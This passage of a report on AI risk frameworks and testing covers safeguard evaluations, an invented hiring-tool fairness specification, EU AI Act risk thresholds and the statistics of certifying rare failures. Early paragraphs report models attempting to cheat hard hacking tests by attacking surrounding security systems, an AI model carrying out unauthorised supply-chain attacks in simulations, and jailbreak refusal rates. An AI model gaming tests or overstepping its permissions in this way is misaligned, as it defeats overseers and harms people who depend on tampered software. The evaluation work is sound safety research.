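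Because it is so hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, much depends on who has the burden of proof. If a model moved to a higher class only after someone had demonstrated the ability, a developer could keep it in a lower class by testing briefly with weak tools. This would resemble the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues fear under EU law. OpenAI in 2026 and Anthropic in 2025 instead strengthened their protections when they could not rule an ability out. Under the EU's compute presumption, it is also up to the developer to argue that its model is harmless.

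OpenAI's framework is less cautious at the first stage. If a model's automated test scores stay below preset levels, the advisory group may conclude that the model has not reached High and recommend nothing more. A low class is therefore only as reliable as those tests. Caution also has a drawback, since OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

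### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

A Critical rating rests on direct tests of what a model can do, so it requires more evidence than a class based on the model's purpose. But evaluators usually disable the safeguards to see the model's full ability, so the results do not show whether those safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* therefore treats assessing cyber abilities and assessing protections as separate steps.

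OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards on its own set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying prompts and needs only one to work. OpenAI relies on further safeguards, including automatic filters and account monitoring, to catch what the model lets through.

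The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that this makes the framework a weak commitment. The objection is fair, because two companies could find the same ability in their models, adopt the same rule and accept very different chances that their safeguards will fail.

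A risk class based on what a model can do also doesn't show how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings can both be true because the models had different opportunities to misbehave in each test. Nobody could have predicted either finding from the Critical rating, and a hospital that uses Astra to summarise patients' records cannot tell from that rating whether the summaries are accurate.

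## Turning a claim of trustworthiness into a testable specification

A hospital that wants accurate summaries, or an employer that wants a fair hiring tool, first has to define what counts as an inaccurate summary or an unfair ranking. Without that definition, no test can disprove the claim that the system is trustworthy, because its maker can always reply that the critic meant a different kind of trustworthiness.

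### Writing a claim that could turn out false

A company can begin by listing the ways its system might fail people. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) does this for a constructed example of AI-assisted recruitment and finds eight hazards. They include CVs and job descriptions that reproduce historical inequalities, poor representation of applicants with unusual careers, and recruiters who rely too heavily on the software. The company could then promise to avoid each hazard.

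The company has to settle eight points to make such a promise testable. The table settles them for the invented hiring tool, which scores applicants for office jobs from 0 to 100. All the table's figures are invented too.

| Point to settle | Question | Answer for the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What should the system do or avoid? | It should not wrongly reject applicants who meet the job's stated requirements |
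| Operating domain | For which inputs, users and conditions? | English-language CVs for office jobs, with the tool's standard settings |
| People affected | Whose results count separately? | Women under 40, women aged 40 or over, men under 40, men aged 40 or over |
| Measure | What will the tester count? | The share of applicants who meet the requirements but score below 50 |
| Acceptance threshold | What is the worst result that still passes? | 5% in each group |
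| Confidence level | How reliable must the statistical method be? | 95%, for each group separately |
| Evidence required | What must the company show? | A test on applications it did not use in training, with two recruiters judging each one without seeing its score |
| Changes that void the claim | When does the evidence expire? | A new version of the model, another cut-off score, another language or another kind of job |

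In each of the four groups, the tool wrongly rejects at most 5% of applicants who meet the stated requirements, at 95% confidence.

The tool only ranks people, so the company has to define what a rejection is. Suppose the company advises recruiters in its instructions to consider only applicants who score at least 50. A lower score is then a rejection in practice. A cut-off by rank would work less well because it would count some rejections caused by a shortage of interviews as mistakes by the tool. If an employer interviews the top 10 applicants and 40 meet the requirements, at least 30 qualified applicants will miss out however good the ranking is.

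The company also needs a way to decide which applicants meet the requirements. Having recruiters compare each application with the written requirements is better than using past hiring decisions, because a test based on those decisions would reward the tool for repeating employers' old preferences. But recruiters can make mistakes and have prejudices of their own.

The claim is also too easy to satisfy by itself, since a tool that gave everybody 100 points would never reject anyone. The company therefore needs another claim alongside it, for example that at least half of the applicants who don't meet the requirements score below 50.

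Setting the limit for each group matters because an average can hide a great deal. Suppose the qualified applicants and the tool's errors were as follows:

| Group | Share of qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 40% | 3% |
| Women under 40 | 35% | 3% |
| Men aged 40 or over | 15% | 4% |
| Women aged 40 or over | 10% | 20% |

The overall rate is 0.40 × 3% + 0.35 × 3% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.10 × 20% = 4.85%. The tool would meet a 5% limit on the overall rate while turning away one in five qualified older women. Testing these four groups can still miss bad results for smaller ones, such as applicants with disabilities, but each additional group requires more test data and often more sensitive data.

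The confidence level allows for luck in the choice of test applications. At 95%, if the test were repeated many times, the upper limit it produced would have to be at or above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. That limit must be 5% or less, so the measured error rate must be below 5%, by a margin that depends on how many applications the company tests.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) recommends that providers write down in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation. A company that decides only after an update has a motive to call the update minor. Some changes void the claim without altering the model. If an employer raises the passing score from 50 to 60, every applicant's score stays the same, but more qualified people fall below the cut-off.

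### What the error rate leaves out

The invented tool could meet the 5% limit even if its maker sold applicants' CVs to advertisers, or if the qualified people it did reject never learned why and had nobody to appeal to. Privacy, explanation and appeal therefore each need a separate claim.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right covers most systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, but applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, EU data protection law comes first where it gives such a right. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation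 must enable people to challenge the decision.

"Clear and meaningful" is no more testable than "trustworthy", but the employer could commit itself to this invented claim:

> When a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, the employer replies within 14 days, describes the tool's part in the decision and names the requirements the application did not appear to meet. For at least 90% of replies, adding the named requirements to a copy of the CV raises its score to 50 or more.

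An examiner can check the first sentence against the employer's correspondence. To check the second, the examiner can edit the CVs and rerun the tool. If a reply gave a lack of accounting experience as the reason for a low score, but adding that experience leaves the score at 35, the reply did not identify what kept the score down. A complete specification would also state a confidence level and the changes that void the claim, as before.

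Such a reply helps an applicant who has accounting experience but described it in words the tool missed, because she now knows what to dispute. She still needs somebody with the power to change the decision, so the employer would also have to commit to hearing appeals. Both commitments depend on the employer's conduct as well as the software, so the tool's maker cannot keep them alone.

### Who should choose the threshold

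No test of the invented tool can show that the limit should be 5% and not 2% or 10%. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that the company should not make this choice. They propose a certification framework in which a public authority first fixes two quantities, before anyone tests the system:

- δ (delta) is the highest acceptable probability of failure.
- ε (epsilon) is the range of variation in the inputs within which the system's answer must stay the same. For a hiring tool, it might include the same CV in another layout, with a few typing errors, or with "led a team" in place of "managed a team".

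Only then does a statistical test, the framework's second stage, check whether the failure rate is within δ.

Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit. Societies choose speed limits by accepting a certain number of accidents in return for mobility, and they cannot make that choice by measuring a car. Experts deliberated for decades to reach aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When an AI developer makes the equivalent choice alone, the people affected cannot see it or object, because it is hidden in details such as the training objective or a cut-off score. Publishing δ lets them challenge it and gives the test a definite result, since anyone who repeats the test with the same δ and ε can confirm or overturn the certificate. A company that must accept a threshold before testing also cannot choose one it already knows it has met.

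These are good reasons for fixing the threshold first, but the two stages do not fully separate value judgements from measurement, because deciding what counts as a failure is also a value judgement. Levy and Perl's method starts from inputs that the system already classifies correctly, and counts a failure when a slight change to an input produces a wrong answer. A tool that gave a qualified woman 30 points for every version of her CV would be stable but unfair. Levy and Perl state that their framework does not cover fairness, so a δ of 5% would not mean the same as the invented company's 5%.

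An authority also needs some measurements before it can choose a sensible limit. If experienced recruiters disagree about 5% of applications, a 0.1% limit on wrongful rejections would be meaningless, because nobody could identify them that precisely.

Levy and Perl admit that a certificate is only as meaningful as its threshold, and they leave open how the authority should reach its decision. Their worked example, an emergency braking system for cars, borrows aviation's threshold of one in a billion and applies it to each hour of operation. That is fine for an illustration, but a regulator who did the same would skip the public deliberation Levy and Perl call for.

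### What the AI Act and the standards specify

Levy and Perl point out that the AI Act sets no numerical level of acceptable risk, and that neither Article 9, on risk management, nor Article 15, on accuracy, specifies what form the evidence must take. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure. Providers must state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

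The Act requires testing as well as paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act leaves the choice of threshold to the provider. If the invented company had chosen 30% instead of 5%, it would have had to defend that figure as appropriate, but there would have been no official figure to check it against.

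European standards have not filled this gap. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two of Europe's official standards organisations, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Public consultation on the draft in Germany closed on 11 November 2026, according to the *AI Risk Management* (2026) page of DIN, the German standards body. A separate standard on accuracy is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date.

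Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a general standard could supply the figures, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They suggest that general standards should define the test methods and that additional standards for each sector should set the thresholds. A standard for hiring could then set one maximum rate of wrong rejections, and employers could compare tools against it.

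That would move the choice from the company to a standards committee. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) questions whether such committees have the legitimacy to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. Their members come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights, and civil society groups often lack the money to take part. The concern has persisted, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

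### "As far as possible" or "reasonable"

Suppose the invented tool meets its 5% error limit, but the company could halve the errors by having a second model rescore every application, which would double the running cost. Whether the company must do so depends on how far the law requires providers to reduce risk. The EU's institutions disagreed about this while negotiating the Act.

| Version of Article 9 | Standard for the remaining risk | How far to reduce risk through design |
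|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | "judged acceptable" | "as far as possible" |
| Parliament's amendments, 2023 | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "as far as technically feasible", involving experts and outside stakeholders when relevant |
| Final Act | "judged to be acceptable" | "in as far as technically feasible" |

A strict reading of the Commission's proposal would have required the company to add the second model whatever it cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who wrote during the negotiations, called this unworkable because a provider can always take one more precaution. They pointed to medical devices, where in 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers weigh costs against risk reduction. After the standard changed, the bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants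 advised manufacturers to keep weighing the costs but to put the calculations in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, like the one courts use in negligence cases. The test depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how burdensome a precaution would be, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. They also suggested a stricter variant from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a company may omit a precaution only if its burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The invented company would have to show that doubling its running costs was grossly disproportionate to the harm that wrong rejections do to qualified applicants.

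Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that a profit-making company will be tempted to judge its own costs unreasonable, and they want regulators and affected groups to have a say. Experience with medical devices suggests that the stricter wording does not remove the temptation either, although their evidence covers how companies and certifiers reacted, not whether device safety changed.

The final Article 9(5) requires both the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the system's overall residual risk to be at a level that "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges. In practice the provider judges first. The phrase "technically feasible" seems to rule out cost as an excuse, since the second model is feasible however expensive it is. But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or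 technical information, and Article 9(4) mentions "an appropriate balance". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the result as ALARP. This interpretation fits the article as a whole better than it fits "technically feasible", but the courts have had no chance to confirm it, because the high-risk rules do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

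### Rights and numbers

Some legal scholars object to putting any figure on harm to fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues report that these scholars see rights as moral limits on what states and companies may do, not as quantities to trade against other goods. On this view, the invented company's 5% looks like permission to wrong one in twenty qualified applicants. The Commission stated in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

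Gasiola and colleagues think rights and quantification are compatible. EU courts already have to gauge how serious an interference with a right is before deciding whether it is proportionate. But Gasiola and colleagues also hold that an interference with the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, so no error rate, however low, could justify it.

The 5% figure is easier to defend if it describes only how often errors happen. It does not measure how much a rejection hurts the applicant or make any particular rejection lawful. An applicant whom the tool marks down because of her age has a grievance even if the tool wrongly rejects only 1% of her group. The company should therefore add rules without a percentage, such as a rule that the tool never uses an applicant's age to calculate a score. The employer still needs procedures for explaining rejections and hearing appeals.

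### Joining the claims in a safety case

An employer wants to know whether each claim is true and whether the claims together justify using the tool. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The more general form is called an assurance case, and *Fair by design* (2024) applies it to fairness.

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that the University of York developed in the 1990s. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), safety-critical industries such as nuclear power used it. The main claim goes at the top, followed by a strategy, which explains why a set of narrower claims would support the main one. Each narrower claim is supported by further claims or by evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists the remaining parts, including context, which sets the scope, and assumptions, which are accepted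 as true without evidence. A hollow diamond marks an unfinished branch.

For the invented tool, the main claim might be that this employer can use it to rank applicants for office jobs without causing them unacceptable harm. The strategy is to take each serious way the tool could harm an applicant and argue that the company or the employer has it under control.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
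|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants in each of the four groups | Test report | The recruiters who judged the applications may share a prejudice |
| The employer's future applicants resemble those in the test (**weakest link**) | None yet, so this is an assumption | The test used applications to other employers |
| Recruiters do not follow the list blindly | Records of how often they overrule it | Recruiters may overrule it more often while somebody is watching |
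| Rejected applicants can get an explanation and an appeal | Correspondence and repeated runs of the tool | Few applicants may ask |
| Applicants' data stay private | Security test and deletion records | Copies may exist outside the system |

The main claim needs all five supporting claims, so small doubts add up. An employer who is 90% sure of each can be only about 59% sure of all five (0.9^5), assuming the doubts are independent. This is a good reason not to judge a safety case by its best evidence, but the 90% is a guess. *Defeater Cards* (2026) cautions that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording each doubt in words, with its possible impact and, if the author dismisses it, the reasons.

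The assumption about future applicants is the weakest part of the argument because the 5% result is of little use to this employer without it, and no evidence supports it yet. The doubt about the recruiters' judgement is also serious, but the company can investigate it by asking a second, more varied panel to judge the same applications. The company cannot learn from its old applications who will apply to a new customer. Suppose many of this employer's applicants have foreign degrees, and hardly anyone in the test did. If the tool does not recognise those degrees, it could wrongly reject far more than 5% of the employer's qualified applicants, even though the company ran the test correctly and reported it honestly.

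## Testing a system and working out how much the results prove

The invented company promised that its hiring tool wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants in each of four groups, at 95% confidence. Even if future applicants resemble those in the test, the company needs enough test cases to rule out luck. A tool that wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants has about an 11% chance of accepting all 10 in a test of 10 qualified applicants.

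### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a tool wrongly rejects a share d of qualified applicants. It gets a randomly chosen one right with probability 1 − d, and n of them in a row with probability (1 − d)^n. A tester who sees no errors in n cases can therefore exclude an error rate of d or higher, at confidence level 1 − α, if

(1 − d)^n ≤ α

Here α is the risk of passing a tool whose true error rate is d. Taking logarithms gives the number of cases:

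n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − d) ≈ ln(1/α) / d

The approximation works when d is small. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the tester needs roughly 3/d cases. For the hiring tool, that is about 60 per group. The exact answer is 59, because 0.95^58 is 5.1%, which is still above the 5% limit, and 0.95^59 is 4.8%.

Lowering the error limit takes many more cases than raising the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% confidence would raise the number of cases the company needs per group from 59 to 90, while a 0.5% error limit at the original 95% confidence would require 598.

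The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the tester draws them at random from the population the claim covers. If all 59 CVs follow one university's template, they are almost the same case repeated 59 times, and the tool's success with them proves little about how it handles other CVs.

### Letting a good tool pass

Bad tools rarely pass a 59-case test that allows no errors. The tool that wrongly rejected 20% of qualified women aged 40 or over would pass in that group with probability 0.8^59, or about two in a million. But good tools can often fail too. A tool with a true error rate of 2%, well within the limit, would pass only 30% of the time (0.98^59).

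Recruiters' mistakes in judging applications make this worse. Suppose 1 in 100 applicants they mark as qualified is not. If the tool correctly gives such an applicant a low score, the test counts that as an error. The chance of at least one such applicant among 59 marked as qualified is about 45%.

The company can allow for a few errors if it tests more applications. If it allows up to k errors, a tool with error rate d must have at most an α chance of making k or fewer:

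Σ C(n, i) × d^i × (1 − d)^(n − i) ≤ α, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases are errors. The table gives three tests that satisfy this condition for the 5% limit.

| Qualified applicants tested in each group | Wrong rejections allowed | Chance that a 5% error rate passes in one group | Chance that a 2% error rate passes in one group | Chance that a 2% error rate passes in all four groups |
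|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 70% | 24% |
| 386 | 12 | 4.9% | 95% | 82% |

The last column shows the effect of requiring every group to pass. With 181 cases per group, a tool that is well within the limit for every group would still fail about three times in four. A company that was confident in its tool would want the largest of these tests, which takes 1,544 qualified applicants in all instead of 236. Women aged 40 or over were 10% of qualified applicants in the invented example, so a random draw would have to include about 3,860 qualified people to find 386 of them. The company can avoid this by sampling each group separately, since it already reports each group separately.

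Testing four groups does not make it easier for a bad tool to pass, because a tool that exceeds the limit in just one group still has to pass in that group, and its chance of doing so is at most 5%. The risk rises when the company can choose which results to report. A tool with a 5% error rate in one group and no errors in the others has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 separate tests with 59 cases per group. The company should therefore set the number of cases and allowed errors beforehand, and disclose every test it ran.

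### How many miles a driverless car would need

Testing a hiring tool against a 5% limit takes an inconvenient but manageable number of trials. The number becomes unmanageable when failures have to be very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars by treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

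A fleet of 10,000 cars would gather the evidence in under seven weeks at the same pace, but a company with that many cars on the road has already released them without waiting for that evidence.

Even 275 million miles is the minimum. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over that distance and would almost certainly fail the test. A more realistic aim is to count the deaths and estimate the rate. The relative uncertainty of such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so an estimate that is within 20% of the true rate, at 95% confidence, requires

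(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations that covers 95% of a normal distribution. At the human rate, 96 deaths take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars. As cars get safer, deaths become rarer and the distance grows.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would show that a car does no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone cannot establish how often driverless cars kill people, and that developers need other methods.

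### RoMA: estimating rare failures from near misses

Levy and Perl use such a method, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), in the second stage of their certification framework. It comes from Levy and Katz (2021). A tester using RoMA measures how close the system comes to failing and extrapolates from that, rather than waiting for it to fail.

The hiring tool can illustrate the idea, again with invented figures. An examiner takes one qualified applicant's CV and makes 1,000 harmless variations of it, with different layouts and a few typing errors. The scores average 62 with a standard deviation of 4, and their histogram looks like a normal distribution, or bell curve. The cut-off of 50 is three standard deviations below the average. About 0.135% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the examiner estimates that about one harmless variation in 740 would get this applicant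 rejected. The examiner can make that estimate even if none of the 1,000 variations scored below 50.

RoMA applies the same reasoning to systems that choose among several answers, such as a program that sorts photographs into categories:

1. The tester picks an input and generates random variations of it, none of which differs from the original by more than a set amount, ε.
2. For each variation, the tester records the highest score that the system gives to any wrong answer.
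3. A statistical test, called Anderson-Darling, checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, the tester applies a Box-Cox transformation, which in effect raises every score to a power chosen to make the distribution look more normal, and checks again. If the second check fails, RoMA gives no result.
4. The tester uses the average and standard deviation to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a chosen level.

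Levy and Katz give the example of 10,000 variations of one photograph. The highest score for a wrong answer averaged 0.499 across the variations, with a standard deviation of 0.059. They counted only confident mistakes, those scoring above 0.6, because a safety system can warn its operator when confidence is low. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 96% of variations should be safe.

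The tester needs the system's scores but not its internal parameters, so an outside examiner can use RoMA on a product whose maker keeps the model secret. However, the result depends heavily on the scores following a normal distribution. In Levy and Katz's experiments on 10,000 small photographs, the untransformed scores passed the check for normality for fewer than 13% of the images. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result for 90% of the images in one experiment and 82% of the cases in another, which varied the size of the changes.

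The method returns no result when the check fails, which is a strength. But Levy and Katz overstate what the check can do when they write that it guarantees the soundness of the scores. A sample can also pass because it is too small to show that the distribution isn't normal, and this problem is worst at the far end of the curve, where the failures are. Suppose one variation in 100,000 triggers a fault and always fails, while the rest follow a normal distribution that implies a failure rate of one in a billion. A sample of 1,000 variations has a 99% chance of containing none of the faulty kind. The tester would then report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is 10,000 times as high. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

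RoMA also covers only random changes, such as scratches on a camera lens. An attacker looks for the rare change that makes a system fail. A good RoMA result for the hiring tool would not show that the tool resists an applicant who keeps changing the wording until the score goes up.

### From one input to a whole category

A RoMA score applies to a single input. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) average the scores of many inputs to judge a whole category. They tested an image classifier with about 800,000 parameters on 100 images from each of ten categories. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. They expected a high score for aeroplanes because they used only pictures of one type, the Airbus A320.

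The averages leave out images that the system gets wrong even without modification. This classifier got 6.3% of unmodified test images wrong, so a robustness score of 99.9% does not mean that it errs on only 0.1% of images.

An average over 100 images may also differ from the average over all possible images, and gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit this error. For n independent values that all lie between a and b, the probability that their average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most

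exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²)

The inequality is attractive here because it does not require robustness scores, which lie between 0 and 1, to follow a normal distribution. With 100 images and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives an upper limit of exp(−0.5), or 61%, on the risk of error, which is too high to be useful.

Levy and colleagues nevertheless report a risk below 0.16% for every category. They got this figure by setting the range of scores at five standard deviations on either side of the average, instead of 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the values cannot cross, but these limits come from the sample and are safe only if the scores are close to normally distributed. The result therefore depends again on the assumption of normality, which is doubtful here. In earlier experiments by Levy and Katz on a different classifier, the scores for cats averaged 97.1%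 with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. One standard deviation above the average would be 106%, which is impossible, so those scores must be strongly skewed.

This flaw is easy to repair. With about 600 images in each category and the full range from 0 to 1, the same 5-point margin would hold at 95% confidence without assuming a normal distribution across images. But 5 points is more than ten times the difference between the best and worst categories, so the margin is far too wide to show that the classifier handles aeroplanes better than cats, let alone that it fails only once in a billion cases.

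### What the validation covers

The best evidence for RoMA is a comparison with exact results. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, used an algorithm called Exact Count, which divides the space of possible inputs into smaller and smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and then adds up the unsafe ones. It finished on six small artificial networks:

| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
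|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

RoMA's results were never more than 1 percentage point away from Exact Count's. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while Exact Count took between three and a half minutes and an hour.

All six networks fail very often, though, and a failure rate of one in ten would be unacceptable in a car's braking system. For a system that is supposed to fail once in a billion cases, an error of 1 percentage point would be ten million times the permitted rate. The comparison shows that RoMA works when failures are common enough for a tester to count, but it provides no evidence about the rare failures for which the method was invented.

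The team also tried five versions of ACAS Xu, a set of networks with about 300 neurons each that help aircraft avoid collisions. RoMA estimated lower failure rates for these, between about 1% and 3%. Exact Count had not finished with any of them after 24 hours, so there are no exact rates to compare with those estimates. When Levy and Perl report the agreement between the two methods, they describe ACAS Xu as small enough for exact calculation, which could lead readers to think the agreement extends to these networks.

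Levy and Perl also tested two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, that had been trained to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. They replaced single letters to imitate typing errors. The results failed the check for a normal distribution even after the transformation, but the estimates of 94.44% and 93.94%, from a sample of 500 sentences, were within 0.17 points of the exact figures for all 1,821. That is encouraging, but failures were again common, at around 6%. Levy and Perl accept that without a normal distribution the result cannot support a formal certificate, and they suggest narrowing the permitted changes until the distribution becomes normal. The examiner would then have to state that the certificate does not cover typing errors, which a hiring tool will soon encounter in real CVs.

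### A target of one in a billion

Levy and Perl give the example of an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians on camera. They divide aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours among failures caused by glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, according to how often a car would encounter each.

Levy and Perl's braking-system case study is better described as a worked proposal than as a test. It has no actual network or images, and it reports no sample size or measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a "structured proof-of-concept" and leave the testing of a real system to future work. In their conclusion, however, they write that the framework, applied to a braking system, "produces a concrete, auditable certificate", although no such certificate exists.

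The units also differ, because RoMA gives a probability of failure per input and the limit is per hour. If the camera supplies 10 images a second, the system processes 36,000 an hour. If we treat the images as independent, a system that failed on one image in a billion would fail about once in 28,000 hours. To average a billion hours between failures, it would have to fail on fewer than three images in 100 trillion.

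Suppose we ignore this and ask only for a failure rate of one in a billion images, at 99% confidence. By the zero-failure rule, the tester needs

ln(100) / 10^−9 ≈ 4.6 billion images

without a single failure. Levy and Perl propose Hoeffding's inequality for this calculation but do not carry it out. If the margin of error has to be as small as the limit itself, the inequality requires

ln(100) / (2 × (10^−9)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 images

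The second number is so much larger because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any average between 0 and 1 and does not use the fact that failures are rare. A computer that tested a million images a second would finish the first test in 77 minutes and the second in about 73,000 years. Even the first test would be hard to carry out, because the 4.6 billion images have to be independent pictures of real traffic, each with a correct label. Altered copies of one street scene are not independent, so a million of them do not count as a million scenes.

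Engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, to appear. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the average to 114 years.

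Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the work enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose developers had removed six bugs, each rarer than most of those before it, and assumed the trend would continue. On that assumption, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. AI companies likewise often retrain a model after it fails a test. Retraining may introduce new faults, so the tests the model passed before retraining count for less, and the company needs fresh test cases.

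Butler and Finelli found one exception. Testing takes much less time when a system receives inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in a test. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A hiring tool is closer to this case than to flight control, since a computer can score CVs much faster than people write them. But Butler and Finelli point out that the tester must also determine whether each answer was right, which can take longer than running the program. For the hiring tool, two recruiters would have to read every application.

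Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the system's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, so an even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. Believing that the system is more reliable than this requires other evidence.

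One candidate is the developer's record, which Littlewood and Strigini show is weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n attempts, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give only 11/12, or about 92%. The calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

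They did not think the billion-hour target foolish. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But they also note that aviation's figure excludes software faults. Levy and Perl, who take the figure as a model for AI, are therefore using a number that aviation did not apply to software. For software, aviation relied on strict rules for how companies develop and check their code. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing of software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

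Statistical tests can show whether a hiring tool meets a limit of a few per cent. Before setting a limit for another system, a regulator should calculate how many independent cases a test would need. If it would need billions, the limit may still be right, but no company will be able to show by testing alone that it has met it.

### What mathematical proof adds

A proof can cover every input in a region without sampling any of them. To prove that a network is stable around an input x₀, a program called a solver takes the network's exact parameters and checks the statement

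for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε, the network gives x the same answer as x₀

The solver either finds an input that breaks the statement or proves that none exists. Such a proof holds for infinitely many inputs, including any that an attacker might look for, and it has no confidence level because it does not depend on chance.

Researchers have proved safety properties of ACAS Xu in this way, even though Exact Count could not finish with it. Showing that a region contains no failures can be easier than measuring what share of it fails. Still, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. That figure is rough because much depends on the network's design and the property to prove, and Levy and colleagues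 mention later tools that can handle larger networks. They too consider proof impractical for language models with billions of parameters. The solver also needs access to those parameters, which companies often keep secret.

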